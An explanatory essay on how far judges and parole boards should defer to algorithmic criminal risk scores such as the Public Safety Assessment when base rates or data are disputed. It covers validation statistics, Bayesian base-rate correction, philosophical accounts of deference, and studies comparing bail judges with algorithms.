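# When decision-makers should defer to algorithmic risk scores if the data or base rates are disputed

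## Risk scores, base rates and degrees of deference

Many criminal justice decisions depend partly on a guess about what a person will do. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to jail or release the person until trial, and sets the conditions of any release. At sentencing, a judge decides whether a person goes to prison and for how long. Parole boards decide who leaves prison early, and probation officers decide how closely to watch the people they supervise. Many of these officials now use a risk score, a number or category computed from recorded facts about a person that estimates the chance of a future event such as a new arrest. In a 2019 survey, close to two thirds of US jurisdictions reported using such a tool before trial, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023).

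Defendants, researchers and reform groups often dispute the data behind these scores and the base rate, which is the share of people in a given group for whom the predicted event occurs. The judge or board must then decide how far to defer to the score over their own judgement. This depends a good deal on which step in making the score is in doubt.

### How a score is made

Most of these tools are fairly simple. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most of the tools in use rely on older actuarial statistics. The only machine-learning system they could identify in use was at Pennsylvania's parole board. Developers typically start with records of past cases. They choose an outcome measure, the recorded event that the score should predict, and look for recorded facts that tended to go with it. They give each fact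 points according to the strength of the link, add up the points and divide the range of totals into categories.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a useful example because its scoring rules are short and public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from 1.5 million cases in nearly 300 US jurisdictions. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that now supports the tool, about half of those cases were usable; in the rest, courts had detained the person or the data were incomplete. Nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have skipped court, so the score is based only on people whom earlier judges chose to release, and its errors about everyone else stay hidden. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

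The rules in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) cover three outcomes. "Failure to appear" means the person missed a hearing and the court issued a warrant or similar response. "New criminal arrest" means any arrest during pretrial release, including one by citation or summons, and "new violent criminal arrest" means such an arrest for a violent offence. The three predictions use nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, prior misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates, and any prior sentence to incarceration. The points for these factors appear to be results from logistic regression, a standard method for relating several factors to a yes-or-no outcome, rounded to whole numbers.

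A 22-year-old, for example, is arrested for a non-violent offence, with another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. On the new-arrest scale he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed court date. That makes 7 of a possible 13, which converts to a score of 5 on a scale of 1 to 6. On the failure-to-appear scale he gets 4 points of 7, which converts to a 4. He gets 2 points on the violence scale, below the 4 needed for a "violence flag". If he were 23, his new-arrest score would be 4.

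The PSA does not recommend release, detention or any condition. Each jurisdiction writes a separate policy, the Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of supervision. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* places a person who scores 4 for failure to appear and 5 for new arrest at Release Level 3, the highest of three, which means weekly check-ins. A matrix from the City of New Orleans has five levels and moves a person up one level for a violence flag. Two people with identical scores can therefore leave court under different conditions because of local policy rather than any statistical finding.

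### Measuring how well a score predicts

Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. A test of this sort, on people other than those the score was built on, is a validation. The violence flag makes the easiest illustration because it has only two values. Scaled to 1,000 people and rounded, the results come out like this:

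| | New violent arrest or charge | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 16 | 112 | 128 |
| No flag | 41 | 831 | 872 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 57 in 1,000, or 5.7%. The threshold, above which a person counts as high risk, is four points. Of the 943 people with no violent arrest or charge, 112 had a flag, so the false positive rate is about 12%. Of the 57 people with a violent arrest or charge, 41 had no flag, so the false negative rate is about 72%.

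Accuracy, the share of people sorted correctly, is 847 in 1,000, or about 85%. A rule that flagged nobody would be more accurate, at 94%, because it would be right about 943 people, but it would find none of the people it was meant to find. When an outcome is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how a rule sorts the many people who don't have that outcome. Violent arrest before trial is usually rarer than in New Mexico's felony cases. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) puts it at typically less than 1% to 3% of people released.

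The flag has some predictive value. About 12.7% of flagged people had a new violent arrest or charge, against 4.7% of the others. But roughly seven in eight flagged people had none, so a judge who took the flag to mean "probably violent" would be badly wrong. A lower threshold would catch some of the 41 missed cases but would also flag more people who do nothing violent. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, deciding how many needless flags to accept for each case caught is a normative choice, and more data would not settle it.

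Researchers mostly report a different figure, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC can be calculated from the table as the average of the share of violent cases with a flag (28%) and the share of other cases without one (88%), which is 0.58. Severson and colleagues report 0.584 for the flag, 0.678 for the new-arrest scale and 0.713 for failure to appear.

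AUC measures only how well a score ranks people by risk. Calibration measures how closely predicted rates match observed rates. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of the people scored at 20% will have the outcome. Halving every probability predicted by a well-calibrated score would leave its AUC unchanged, but the score would then understate everyone's risk by half. Calibration is therefore the main concern when the base rate is disputed.

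Systematic reviews provide considerable evidence on how well risk tools rank people. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, with AUCs that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give as 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found 36 validation studies covering 597,665 people. In the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Smaller studies, and those with developers as co-authors, typically reported higher AUCs. The pretrial reviewers describe their results as mostly "good to excellent" and the sentencing reviewers describe theirs as "poor to moderate", although the two ranges largely overlap. As Fazel and colleagues note, benchmarks for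 labelling an AUC are inconsistent, so the AUCs are a better guide than the labels.

Only two of the 36 sentencing studies reported calibration, both for the Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there turned out to be. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, with a margin of error wide enough to include perfect calibration. Two studies of one tool are little evidence of how well other tools are calibrated. For most tools, a sentencing judge who wants to know the probability behind a "high risk" label will find no published check of it in that literature.

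### Four degrees of deference

At the lowest degree of deference, the decision-maker may not use the score at all. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a US reform group that had earlier promoted pretrial tools, moved to this position in 2020. It argued that the tools' predictions are very weak guesses, based on information gathered in a racially unequal system, and that the mathematics makes them seem more authoritative than they are. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin replied that judges will estimate risk anyway, usually within a few minutes and from much the same records, and that unaided judgement is less accurate and harder to inspect. Judges are the right comparison, but a score that outperforms them on paper may change little once they see it, which is why researchers have run randomised trials of the PSA.

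Under most official guidance, the score is one factor among others, and judges have discretion over how to weigh it with whatever else they know. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, report that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations as advice in this way. This category is broad enough to include both judges who give the score almost no weight and judges who follow it nine times in ten.

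A score can also work as a presumption, so that its recommendation stands unless the decision-maker gives reasons for an override (a decision that departs from it). The PSA matrix comes close to this. Each cell holds a "presumptive" release level, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises jurisdictions to limit the situations in which judges depart from that level, so that exceptions do not overshadow the rule. The force of such a presumption depends on whether a judge must explain an override, and to whom.

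At the highest degree of deference, the score is binding and no one can override it. Warren and colleagues say that algorithms alone should never determine guilt, charges or sentences. In Louisiana, however, a score determines who is eligible for parole.

Decision-makers can give the same tool different degrees of deference for different decisions. The PSA's scores set a presumptive level of supervision for people whom a judge has already decided to release. But Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* says that no matrix may recommend detention and that the scores alone should not justify it. Its stated reason is that courts allow pretrial detention only in limited circumstances. Unnecessary weeks in jail can also do more harm than an unnecessary weekly check-in, such as costing someone a job.

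### Four kinds of dispute

A defendant who objects that a score rests on bad data may be making any of four complaints, and a remedy for one can fail to address another.

The dispute may be about the base rate. In the New Mexico study, 35% of people in the First Judicial District missed court, against 21% in the Thirteenth. The failure-to-appear scale ranked people about equally well in both districts, with AUCs of 0.704 and 0.700, so the AUCs do not reveal the difference in base rates. Across the two districts together, 48.5% of people with the worst failure-to-appear score came to court, compared with 60% for the same score in Boone County's matrix. Some of that difference may come from the New Mexico sample, which held only felony cases, but a judge who used Boone County's percentages in Santa Fe would probably be too optimistic. Jurisdictions commonly borrow percentages when they first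 adopt the PSA because they do not yet know their own rates, and the matrix guide suggests looking at rates from the places where the tool was developed. The usual remedy is recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities to local rates without changing the points.

Recalibration does not resolve a dispute about the outcome measure. Arrests depend partly on how the police behave, so if officers arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests perfectly and still misstate who offends. This problem is called measurement bias. Chohlas-Wood, writing for the Brookings Institution, gives the example of marijuana. Estimates put use at roughly equal rates across racial groups, but courts have convicted Black Americans of possession more often, so a model trained on convictions would rate them as higher risk. More data of the same kind would reproduce the error. Chohlas-Wood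 suggests predicting violent-crime convictions instead, which seem to track real victimisation better. These convictions are rarer, however, which creates the problems shown in the table of 1,000 people.

A score may also predict poorly for people unlike those it was built on. Policy Research Associates describe a widely used pretrial tool that failed to predict missed court dates among Native American defendants in rural South Dakota, a group and setting absent from earlier validation studies. The standard answer is to validate the score locally, but that takes good local records. To validate the Public Safety Assessment in New Mexico, Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases from six districts and dropped about four-fifths of them, largely because jail data were unreliable; many release logs were handwritten or poorly scanned. Race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the remaining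 cases, so they could not test whether the tool works equally well across racial groups.

Finally, the computation may be wrong because of a mistaken entry or a faulty formula. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit scoring by hand for this reason, and they require every report to list the person's result on each of the nine factors, which lets the defence check them. Software can still calculate a score from a false entry. Suppose a court had dismissed the 22-year-old's pending charge the week before his arrest, but the database still listed it. Removing that entry would lower his new-arrest score from 5 to 3, and in Boone County he would check in twice a month instead of every week.

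## How a disputed base rate changes what a score supports

Suppose a court orders electronic monitoring for anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 30%, and a defendant's score is 40%. The developers built the score in a state where 30% of people reoffended, but the defence lawyer says the local rate is 15%. The judge's decision should depend on why the threshold is 30% and what a score of 40% becomes at the lower base rate.

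### Where a threshold comes from

A judge can err by restricting someone who would have stayed out of trouble (a false positive) or by not restricting someone who goes on to reoffend (a false negative). Let C_FP and C_FN be the costs of these errors, and p the probability of reoffending. Monitoring the defendant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving them alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Monitoring is the cheaper choice when

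p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a needless monitoring order does 3 units of harm and a missed reoffence does 7, the threshold for imposing the order is a 30% chance of reoffending, or 3/(3+7). If the two harms were equal, it would be 50%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule and notes that it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a very large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a mild restriction can make sense for someone who will probably not reoffend.

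Elkan also insists on measuring the harm of every outcome from the same baseline. This matters for detention because the simple rule treats correct decisions as harmless, but jail harms people whether or not they would have offended. If detention does harm D for certain, and release leads with probability p to a crime that does harm V, then detention does less expected harm only when p is above D / V.

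Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure these harms in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*. They asked survey respondents how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of various crimes. The median respondent equated one day in jail with a burglary, three days with a robbery and a month with an aggravated assault. By those answers, D equals V when a month's detention prevents one assault, so the threshold is 100%. In studies of one widely used tool, people in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to detain forty of them for a month to prevent one such offence. The Appeal's article on the survey, *virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail*, puts the harm of that policy at 40 times the harm it would avert.

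Rearrests miss the crimes that police never solve, but offences would have to outnumber rearrests by about forty to one to close that gap. A more promising reply is that some violent crimes are far worse than an assault, which would lower the threshold. Giving the accused person's welfare less weight would also lower it. Stevenson and Mayson give it full weight because the law prohibits punishment before trial, though they grant that this can seem unjust when the person is credibly alleged to have threatened someone. A better score would not resolve these disagreements about values.

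### Correcting a score for a new base rate

The correction is easiest to follow in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 40% is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.667. By Bayes' theorem, the odds for a person with a given record are the odds for the whole population multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that record is among people who reoffend than among people who don't. If the likelihood ratio is the same in both places, only the population's odds need replacing:

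new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Here π is the base rate where the developers built the score and π′ is the base rate where the judge uses it. The defendant's new odds are 0.667 × (0.15/0.85) / (0.30/0.70), or about 0.275. That is a probability of about 21.5%, so the defendant no longer meets the 30% threshold.

The same result appears in a count of people. Suppose 14% of those who reoffend have a record like the defendant's, as do 9% of those who don't. Among 2,000 people in each place:

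| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, people with the defendant's record | 84 | 42 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| Of these, people with the defendant's record | 126 | 153 |
| Share of people with that record who reoffend | 84 of 210 (40%) | 42 of 195 (21.5%) |

Halving the base rate lowers high scores by a smaller proportion than low ones. A score of 90% falls to about 79%, while a score of 5% falls to about 2%. But the formula multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. This is how a tool can have almost the same AUC in two New Mexico districts with very different rates of missed court dates.

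The formula assumes that a given record is as common among local reoffenders as among reoffenders elsewhere, and likewise for people who don't reoffend. Statisticians call this label shift. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that it holds in many medical settings, where a disease produces the symptoms and only its prevalence varies. Where causation runs from the recorded facts to a later event, they recommend other methods, such as survival analysis, which models the time until an event. A past conviction is not a symptom of a future offence, so it is far from obvious that criminal risk scores meet the assumption.

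The reason for the lower local rate therefore matters. The local court may see fewer people with long records, while people with any given record reoffend as often as they do elsewhere. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) distinguishes this situation, called covariate shift, from label shift. Under covariate shift the defendant's 40% is still right, and changing it to 21.5% would introduce an error. Alternatively, people may behave identically in both places while local police make half as many arrests, missing offences at random. Every probability of rearrest would then halve, and 40% would become 20%. But the defendant's conduct would be the same, so a judge who cares about offences rather than arrests would have no reason to lower the estimate.

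All of these explanations fit a base rate of 15%, so the judge cannot tell from the base rate alone which one is true. A record of outcomes for local people with the same score would help. *A generalized approach to label shift* also proposes a weaker assumption for mixed cases. Under this assumption, the link between the outcome and a chosen fact, such as age, may change, as long as the other facts keep the same distribution among people who share that fact and the outcome.

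The correction also has to start from a calibrated probability. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), a paper on estimating an unknown base rate in a new population, notes that classifiers often give over-confident probabilities that need calibrating first. Many criminal justice tools give judges a category or a number from 1 to 6 rather than a probability. An agency can also get the arithmetic wrong, as happened for years with the Dutch tool OXREC.

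### When the dispute decides the case

A judge does not always need to know who is right about the base rate. For the defendant with a score of 40%, the corrected probability equals the 30% threshold when the local base rate is about 21.6%. If one expert says the local rate is 25% and another says 35%, the corrected score is between 34% and 46%, so monitoring meets the threshold whichever expert is right. If the experts say 15% and 30%, their estimates fall on opposite sides of 21.6%, and the decision depends on which one is right.

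Even that wider disagreement will not change the decision for most defendants. Someone scored at 20% is below the threshold at both base rates, and someone scored at 70% is above it at both, because their corrected score is still 49%. Only people with original scores between 30% and about 51% would get a different decision depending on which expert the judge believed. Flores and colleagues make the related point that a score can support good decisions even if its probabilities are badly off at the extremes, provided that they are right near the threshold. When the base rate is uncertain, the probabilities have to be right across a wider band.

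The same dispute can matter for one decision and be irrelevant to another. At either base rate, the defendant's estimated risk is above a 10% threshold for a weekly phone call and below a 60% threshold for detention. A court considering only those two options does not need to resolve the dispute.

Inside the contested band, the judge must still make a decision. One approach is to treat the base rate as uncertain. A judge who thought 15% and 30% equally likely could pool the two columns of the table, which gives 126 reoffenders among 405 people with the defendant's record, or about 31%. That is just enough for monitoring. Another approach is to require the state to prove its base rate, and to use 15% if it fails. This accepts a higher expected loss to avoid restricting people based on a number that nobody has established. The arithmetic does not show which approach is right, but it does show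 that few cases depend on the choice.

All of this depends on which base rates count as plausible. A party can make almost any score look contestable by proposing a wide enough range, so a judge should ask what data support each end of it.

### One person, many base rates

Besides disputing the base rate in one place, people can dispute which group's rate to use. The defendant belongs to many groups, such as those defined by his sex, age, charge and neighbourhood, and each has its own base rate. Those rates do not determine which one to use for him. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

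In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), the philosopher Lily Hu gives the example of Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. All four figures are correct, but if the threshold were 75%, Emily would be above it as a white person and below it as a woman.

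In this example the tool is calibrated by race, by age, and for each combination of race and age, but not by sex. Hu argues that writers on fairness assume, without argument, that race is the right group to look at when they say, as they commonly do, that a score calibrated within racial groups "means the same thing" for everyone. Developers can't fix the problem by testing more groups, because any imperfect tool is miscalibrated for some group, even if that group is only the people it is wrong about.

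Hu regards using the narrowest group for which there are data as a partial heuristic at best. Adding facts about Emily soon leaves her as the only member of the group. If a score already gives points for being under 23, adjusting it for the higher base rate among young people would count age twice. The correction is for moving a score between populations, so a lawyer misuses it by applying it to a group that the score already takes into account.

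A risk score depends partly on which factors the developers chose, and different developers choose differently. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020), in *Forks Over Knives*, cite *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case in which one tool classified a man as high risk for sexual reoffending and another classified him as average risk. One tool had three categories and the other had five, so the labels may differ more than the underlying probabilities do. Still, a court that saw only one report would not have known that another tool could classify him differently. Greene and colleagues recommend that developers document the reasonable choices they could have made and compute how a person's score varies across them. A judge could use that range like a range of base rates, by checking whether all of it falls on one side of the threshold.

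Even a well-chosen group supplies only a past frequency. *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* (2023) separates three steps in arguments from crime statistics: the statistic, its projection into the future, and the policy proposed in response. Disputes tend to focus on the policy, but the projection may fail if, for example, a court has started sending text reminders since the developers collected their data. Some defendants object to any inference from a group. Eric Loomis argued before Wisconsin's highest court that he had a right to an individualized sentence.

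### Letting the score replace one's own view

Once a judge has a probability they are willing to use, they still have to decide whether and how to combine it with everything else they know about the person. Under one rule, called pre-emption, the score replaces the judge's own reasons for thinking the person risky or safe.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main argument for this rule, which philosophers including Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski developed for human authorities. If an authority reliably outperforms someone, that person will be right most often by adopting the authority's answer, since mixing in their own weaker evidence risks making them less accurate. Ferreira's *Inscrutable processes* defends following guidance that one cannot check. A child who stays away from the stove because their parents said so avoids burns just as well as one who understands heat.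 Similarly, courts sometimes accept another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning because they lack the expertise to judge the matter.

Ferreira holds that we should judge such a process by its outcomes, and assumes that the process succeeds. When the base rate is disputed, the parties disagree about whether it does. A track record also covers only a particular task in a particular place. A score may rank defendants well in a new county and still overstate everyone's risk there. A judge could reasonably defer to that score on whether one defendant is riskier than another, but not on whether either defendant's risk is above 30%.

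Another objection is that the score may omit something decisive. If the defendant has been in hospital with two broken legs since the arrest, a score built from criminal records will not reflect that. Lange thinks AI makes this worse, because users who know a system usually performs well may assume it already accounts for their own reasons. Lange also argues that pre-emption can entrench a bad authority, and that it leaves people with no reasons of their own when the system provides none. These worries apply less to a tool like the Public Safety Assessment, whose points anyone can look up. But a judge who sees only a 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 may still forget that it rests on nine facts, none about work, health or family.

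Pre-emption is easier to defend if it covers only the prediction. Makins (2024), in *Algorithms Advise, Humans Decide*, makes this distinction for a proposed AI system that would predict the treatment preferences of patients who cannot decide for themselves. Makins argues that three prominent objections to the system apply only to letting it determine treatment by itself, and that they support using its predictions as evidence. Similarly, a judge could let a score settle the probability p but not the threshold, which depends on the severity of each kind of error, which no tool has measured.

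### Weighing the score with other evidence

Lange prefers a total evidence view, which treats the score as a contributory reason that the judge weighs together with their other reasons. In practice, this is closer to a presumption in favor of the score. On this view, users should defer by default, and withhold or revisit their deference when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

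These conditions fit risk scores well. A borrowed base rate is a mismatch of domain, arrest data can be a source of systematic bias, and two authorities disagreed about the man in *State v. Gordon*. But so many courts use scores outside the places where they were developed that judges who applied the conditions strictly would withhold deference most of the time. Lange accepts that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities. If someone can correct the base rate, though, a corrected score is probably better than no score, so this kind of mismatch seems to me a reason to adjust the score before deciding how much to defer to it.

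The best-known danger in adding one's own reasons to a score is double counting. Suppose the defendant missed a court date last year, and the score's developers found that a missed date doubles the odds of the outcome. The corrected probability of 21.5% already includes this. A judge who notices the missed date in the file and doubles the odds again will arrive at about 35%, which puts the defendant back above the 30% threshold and undoes most of the base-rate correction.

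Lange's condition about independent reasons is a partial answer, because it allows only facts that the system plausibly left out. But a fact can be missing from the list of factors and still overlap with them. Unemployment is not one of the nine factors in the Public Safety Assessment, but if unemployed people tend to have more prior convictions, the score already includes part of unemployment's predictive value. The safest facts to add are those that have little to do with the person's record, such as the two broken legs.

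The judge then has to decide how much weight to give a new fact. To bring the defendant's original 40% down to 30%, a job offer would have to cut the odds of reoffending by more than a third. Probably nobody has measured whether a job offer does that for people with this record. Judges will guess differently, which will remove some of the consistency that made the score attractive. Lange concedes that the view is demanding in practice. A defender of pre-emption can reply that a judge who weighs evidence badly would do better not to weigh it. Research on bail judges can help show whether human overrides improve on scores. But the difficulty is smaller when the new fact is overwhelming, which is also when it matters most that the judge can use it.

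### When a mistake would wrong someone

Both of these rules are about accuracy. Under a third approach, moral encroachment, the evidence a person needs depends partly on how a mistake would affect someone else.

In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger discusses a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin hosted at the Cosmos Club, where he was one of very few Black members and nearly all the attendants were Black. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Tamar Gendler, whom Bolinger quotes, observed that the woman's assumption took full account of the base rate, which makes it surprisingly hard to say what she did wrong. Some philosophers, including Rima Basu, hold that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. Bolinger thinks this is probably true but does not rely on it.

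Bolinger distinguishes confidence in a claim from acceptance, which means treating the question as closed and no longer considering that one might be wrong. Acceptance is rational only if the remaining chance of error is too small to affect what one should do, given the stakes, or if the evidence is of a kind that rules out error more directly. Group statistics are usually not that kind of evidence. If only 25 of 500 spectators at an event paid, each is 95% likely to have sneaked in, yet it would seem wrong to fine one of them on that basis. Bolinger adds that mistakes based on race do more harm than isolated ones, because the same people suffer them repeatedly.

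A judge can use a risk score without accepting anything in this sense, because keeping 21.5% in mind and comparing it with a threshold still allows for the likelihood that the defendant will not reoffend. Bolinger's argument applies more to a judge who reads "high risk" and then treats the person as a future offender. It also affects the threshold. If repeated mistakes against a group raise the weight given to a false positive from 3 to 6, the threshold rises from 30% to 46%, and even the uncorrected score of 40% falls short. Bolinger also suggests that if an error would be harmful enough, perhaps no merely statistical evidence short of certainty would be sufficient. Applied strictly to detention, that would rule out relying on any actuarial score alone.

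The main objection is that ignoring a true base rate only moves the harm to other people. Suppose 30% of the 2,000 people in the table really do reoffend, but a judge insists on using 15%. The judge would leave all 210 people with the defendant's record unmonitored, and 84 of them would reoffend, causing 588 units of harm at 7 units each. If monitoring worked perfectly, monitoring all 210 would have caused only 378 units, 3 for each of the 126 people who did not need it. Conversely, a judge who used 30% where the true rate is 15% would needlessly monitor 153 people, causing 459 units of harm to prevent 294 units from the 42 who would reoffend.

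Bolinger can reply that the argument already counts harm to possible victims, because it allows a person to accept a risky conclusion when wrongly failing to accept it would risk something of similar weight. Raising the threshold only for groups that have suffered repeated mistakes is harder to defend. Two people with the same corrected risk would then get different decisions because of their group, which is awkward for a view that starts from the idea that it was wrong to judge Franklin by his race.

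The objection also depends on the base rate being accurate. If many of the 84 recorded reoffences reflect heavier policing rather than more crime, setting the rate aside harms potential victims less than this arithmetic suggests, and using it does more harm to the people it describes.

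## Bail judges compared with an algorithm

Probably the best objection to limiting deference is that a judge who defers less to a score has to rely more on their own judgement, and people usually predict worse than formulas do. Even a score with crude factors and an outdated base rate may predict better than the judge who would overrule it.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl made this comparison famous in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He collected about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted the same things, such as students' grades or parole violations. In almost all of them, the rules did at least as well as the clinicians.

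Later reviews mostly agree. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues of 41 studies, which found statistical methods reliably better than human judgment across a range of outcomes and "clearly superior" for violence and other crime. One likely reason is that a formula gives a prior conviction the same weight every time, while a person may give it more weight on one day than another.

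Meehl allowed for an exception when someone knows a rare and plainly decisive fact that the formula leaves out. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. The defendant in hospital with two broken legs is a similar case. But Meehl and his later co-authors warned that people who are free to make exceptions make too many of them. A judge's overrides should improve on the score if most of them rest on facts like a broken leg, and make it worse if most rest on hunches.

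### Why the comparison is difficult

It is hard to check which is true by counting how often the judge and the score were each right when they disagreed, because the people in jail have no outcomes to count. This is called the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions that the system is meant to improve.

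Assuming that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same record can make a sensible detention look needless. Suppose two men have identical records, but one of them threatened a witness. The judge jails him and releases the other, who stays out of trouble. Under the assumption, the jailed man would have stayed out of trouble too. If he had made no threat and the judge had jailed him for slouching, the assumption might be about right, but the court's records would look the same.

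Jon Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges, however, release many more defendants than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court. A strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers use the algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk and count the riskiest ten as jailed. If six of those ten had missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did. The algorithm has matched the strict judge's release rate with three fewer missed court dates. Because the lenient judge released all 80, the researchers know whether each of them came to court.

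This method can't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to make assumptions about how much riskier these defendants were than their records suggested, and tried a range of assumptions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The simulated decisions could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

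The New York judges seem to have paid too much attention to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offenses and to treat low-risk people charged with serious ones as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed additional people from all parts of the risk range, rather than working down from the riskiest. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. The model copied their general habits, good and bad, but applied them consistently.

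These gains came from a machine-learning model built for the study, so they don't show what an older points-based tool would achieve. Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the same data and reached a more cautious conclusion. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk, and that replacing their decisions where they made those mistakes would help. Whether replacing every decision would help depended on how one valued the different outcomes. In another study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, judges working alone made fewer errors than they would have made by following the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations. Whether judges or algorithms do better, and by how much, therefore depends on which algorithm is used.

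### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

The New York study compared judges with an algorithm they had never seen. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who were shown a score and could override it, which is closer to the decision most courts face.

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had built its own points-based tool, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation. A new-arrest score of 6, which about 16% of defendants had, always produced a recommendation to detain. The report also contained information the tool did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's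 address and any concerns the pretrial officer had. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes.

They overrode the tool often. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A judge who overrides the algorithm may disagree with it about who is risky, or may accept its ranking but want to release more people. To separate these explanations, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they tested whether the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved better than the people the judge released.

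Selective labels get in the way again, because the judge will have jailed some of those low-scoring people. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this in steps:

1. They took everyone with a score at or below some cutoff. For each judge, they worked out what share of this group the judge released, and what share of those released went on to miss court or be arrested (which they call misconduct).
2. They plotted the 62 judges as points and drew a line through them. Since the court assigned cases almost at random within each shift, a judge who released the whole group would reveal its true misconduct rate. The line estimates that rate by extending the pattern to a release rate of 100%.
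3. They repeated this for many cutoffs, which gave the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate at each release rate.
4. They compared each judge with the algorithm's rate at the same point.

The tool recommended releasing about 84.5% of defendants. The line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for that group and 14.7% for all defendants. A judge who released the same share and had a misconduct rate of 17% would therefore have chosen worse than both the algorithm and someone choosing at random.

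Most judges did worse than the algorithm, and their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than random choice. The second estimate is much less certain than the first, because its standard error of 14 points means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges.

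Releasing everybody would have led to more misconduct in total, although the paper points out that it would have lowered the rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. Courts released 83% of defendants, so out of every 1,000 people arrested, about 132 were released and then missed court or were arrested again. Releasing all 1,000 would raise that to 147. The difference between the two rates is also only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate.

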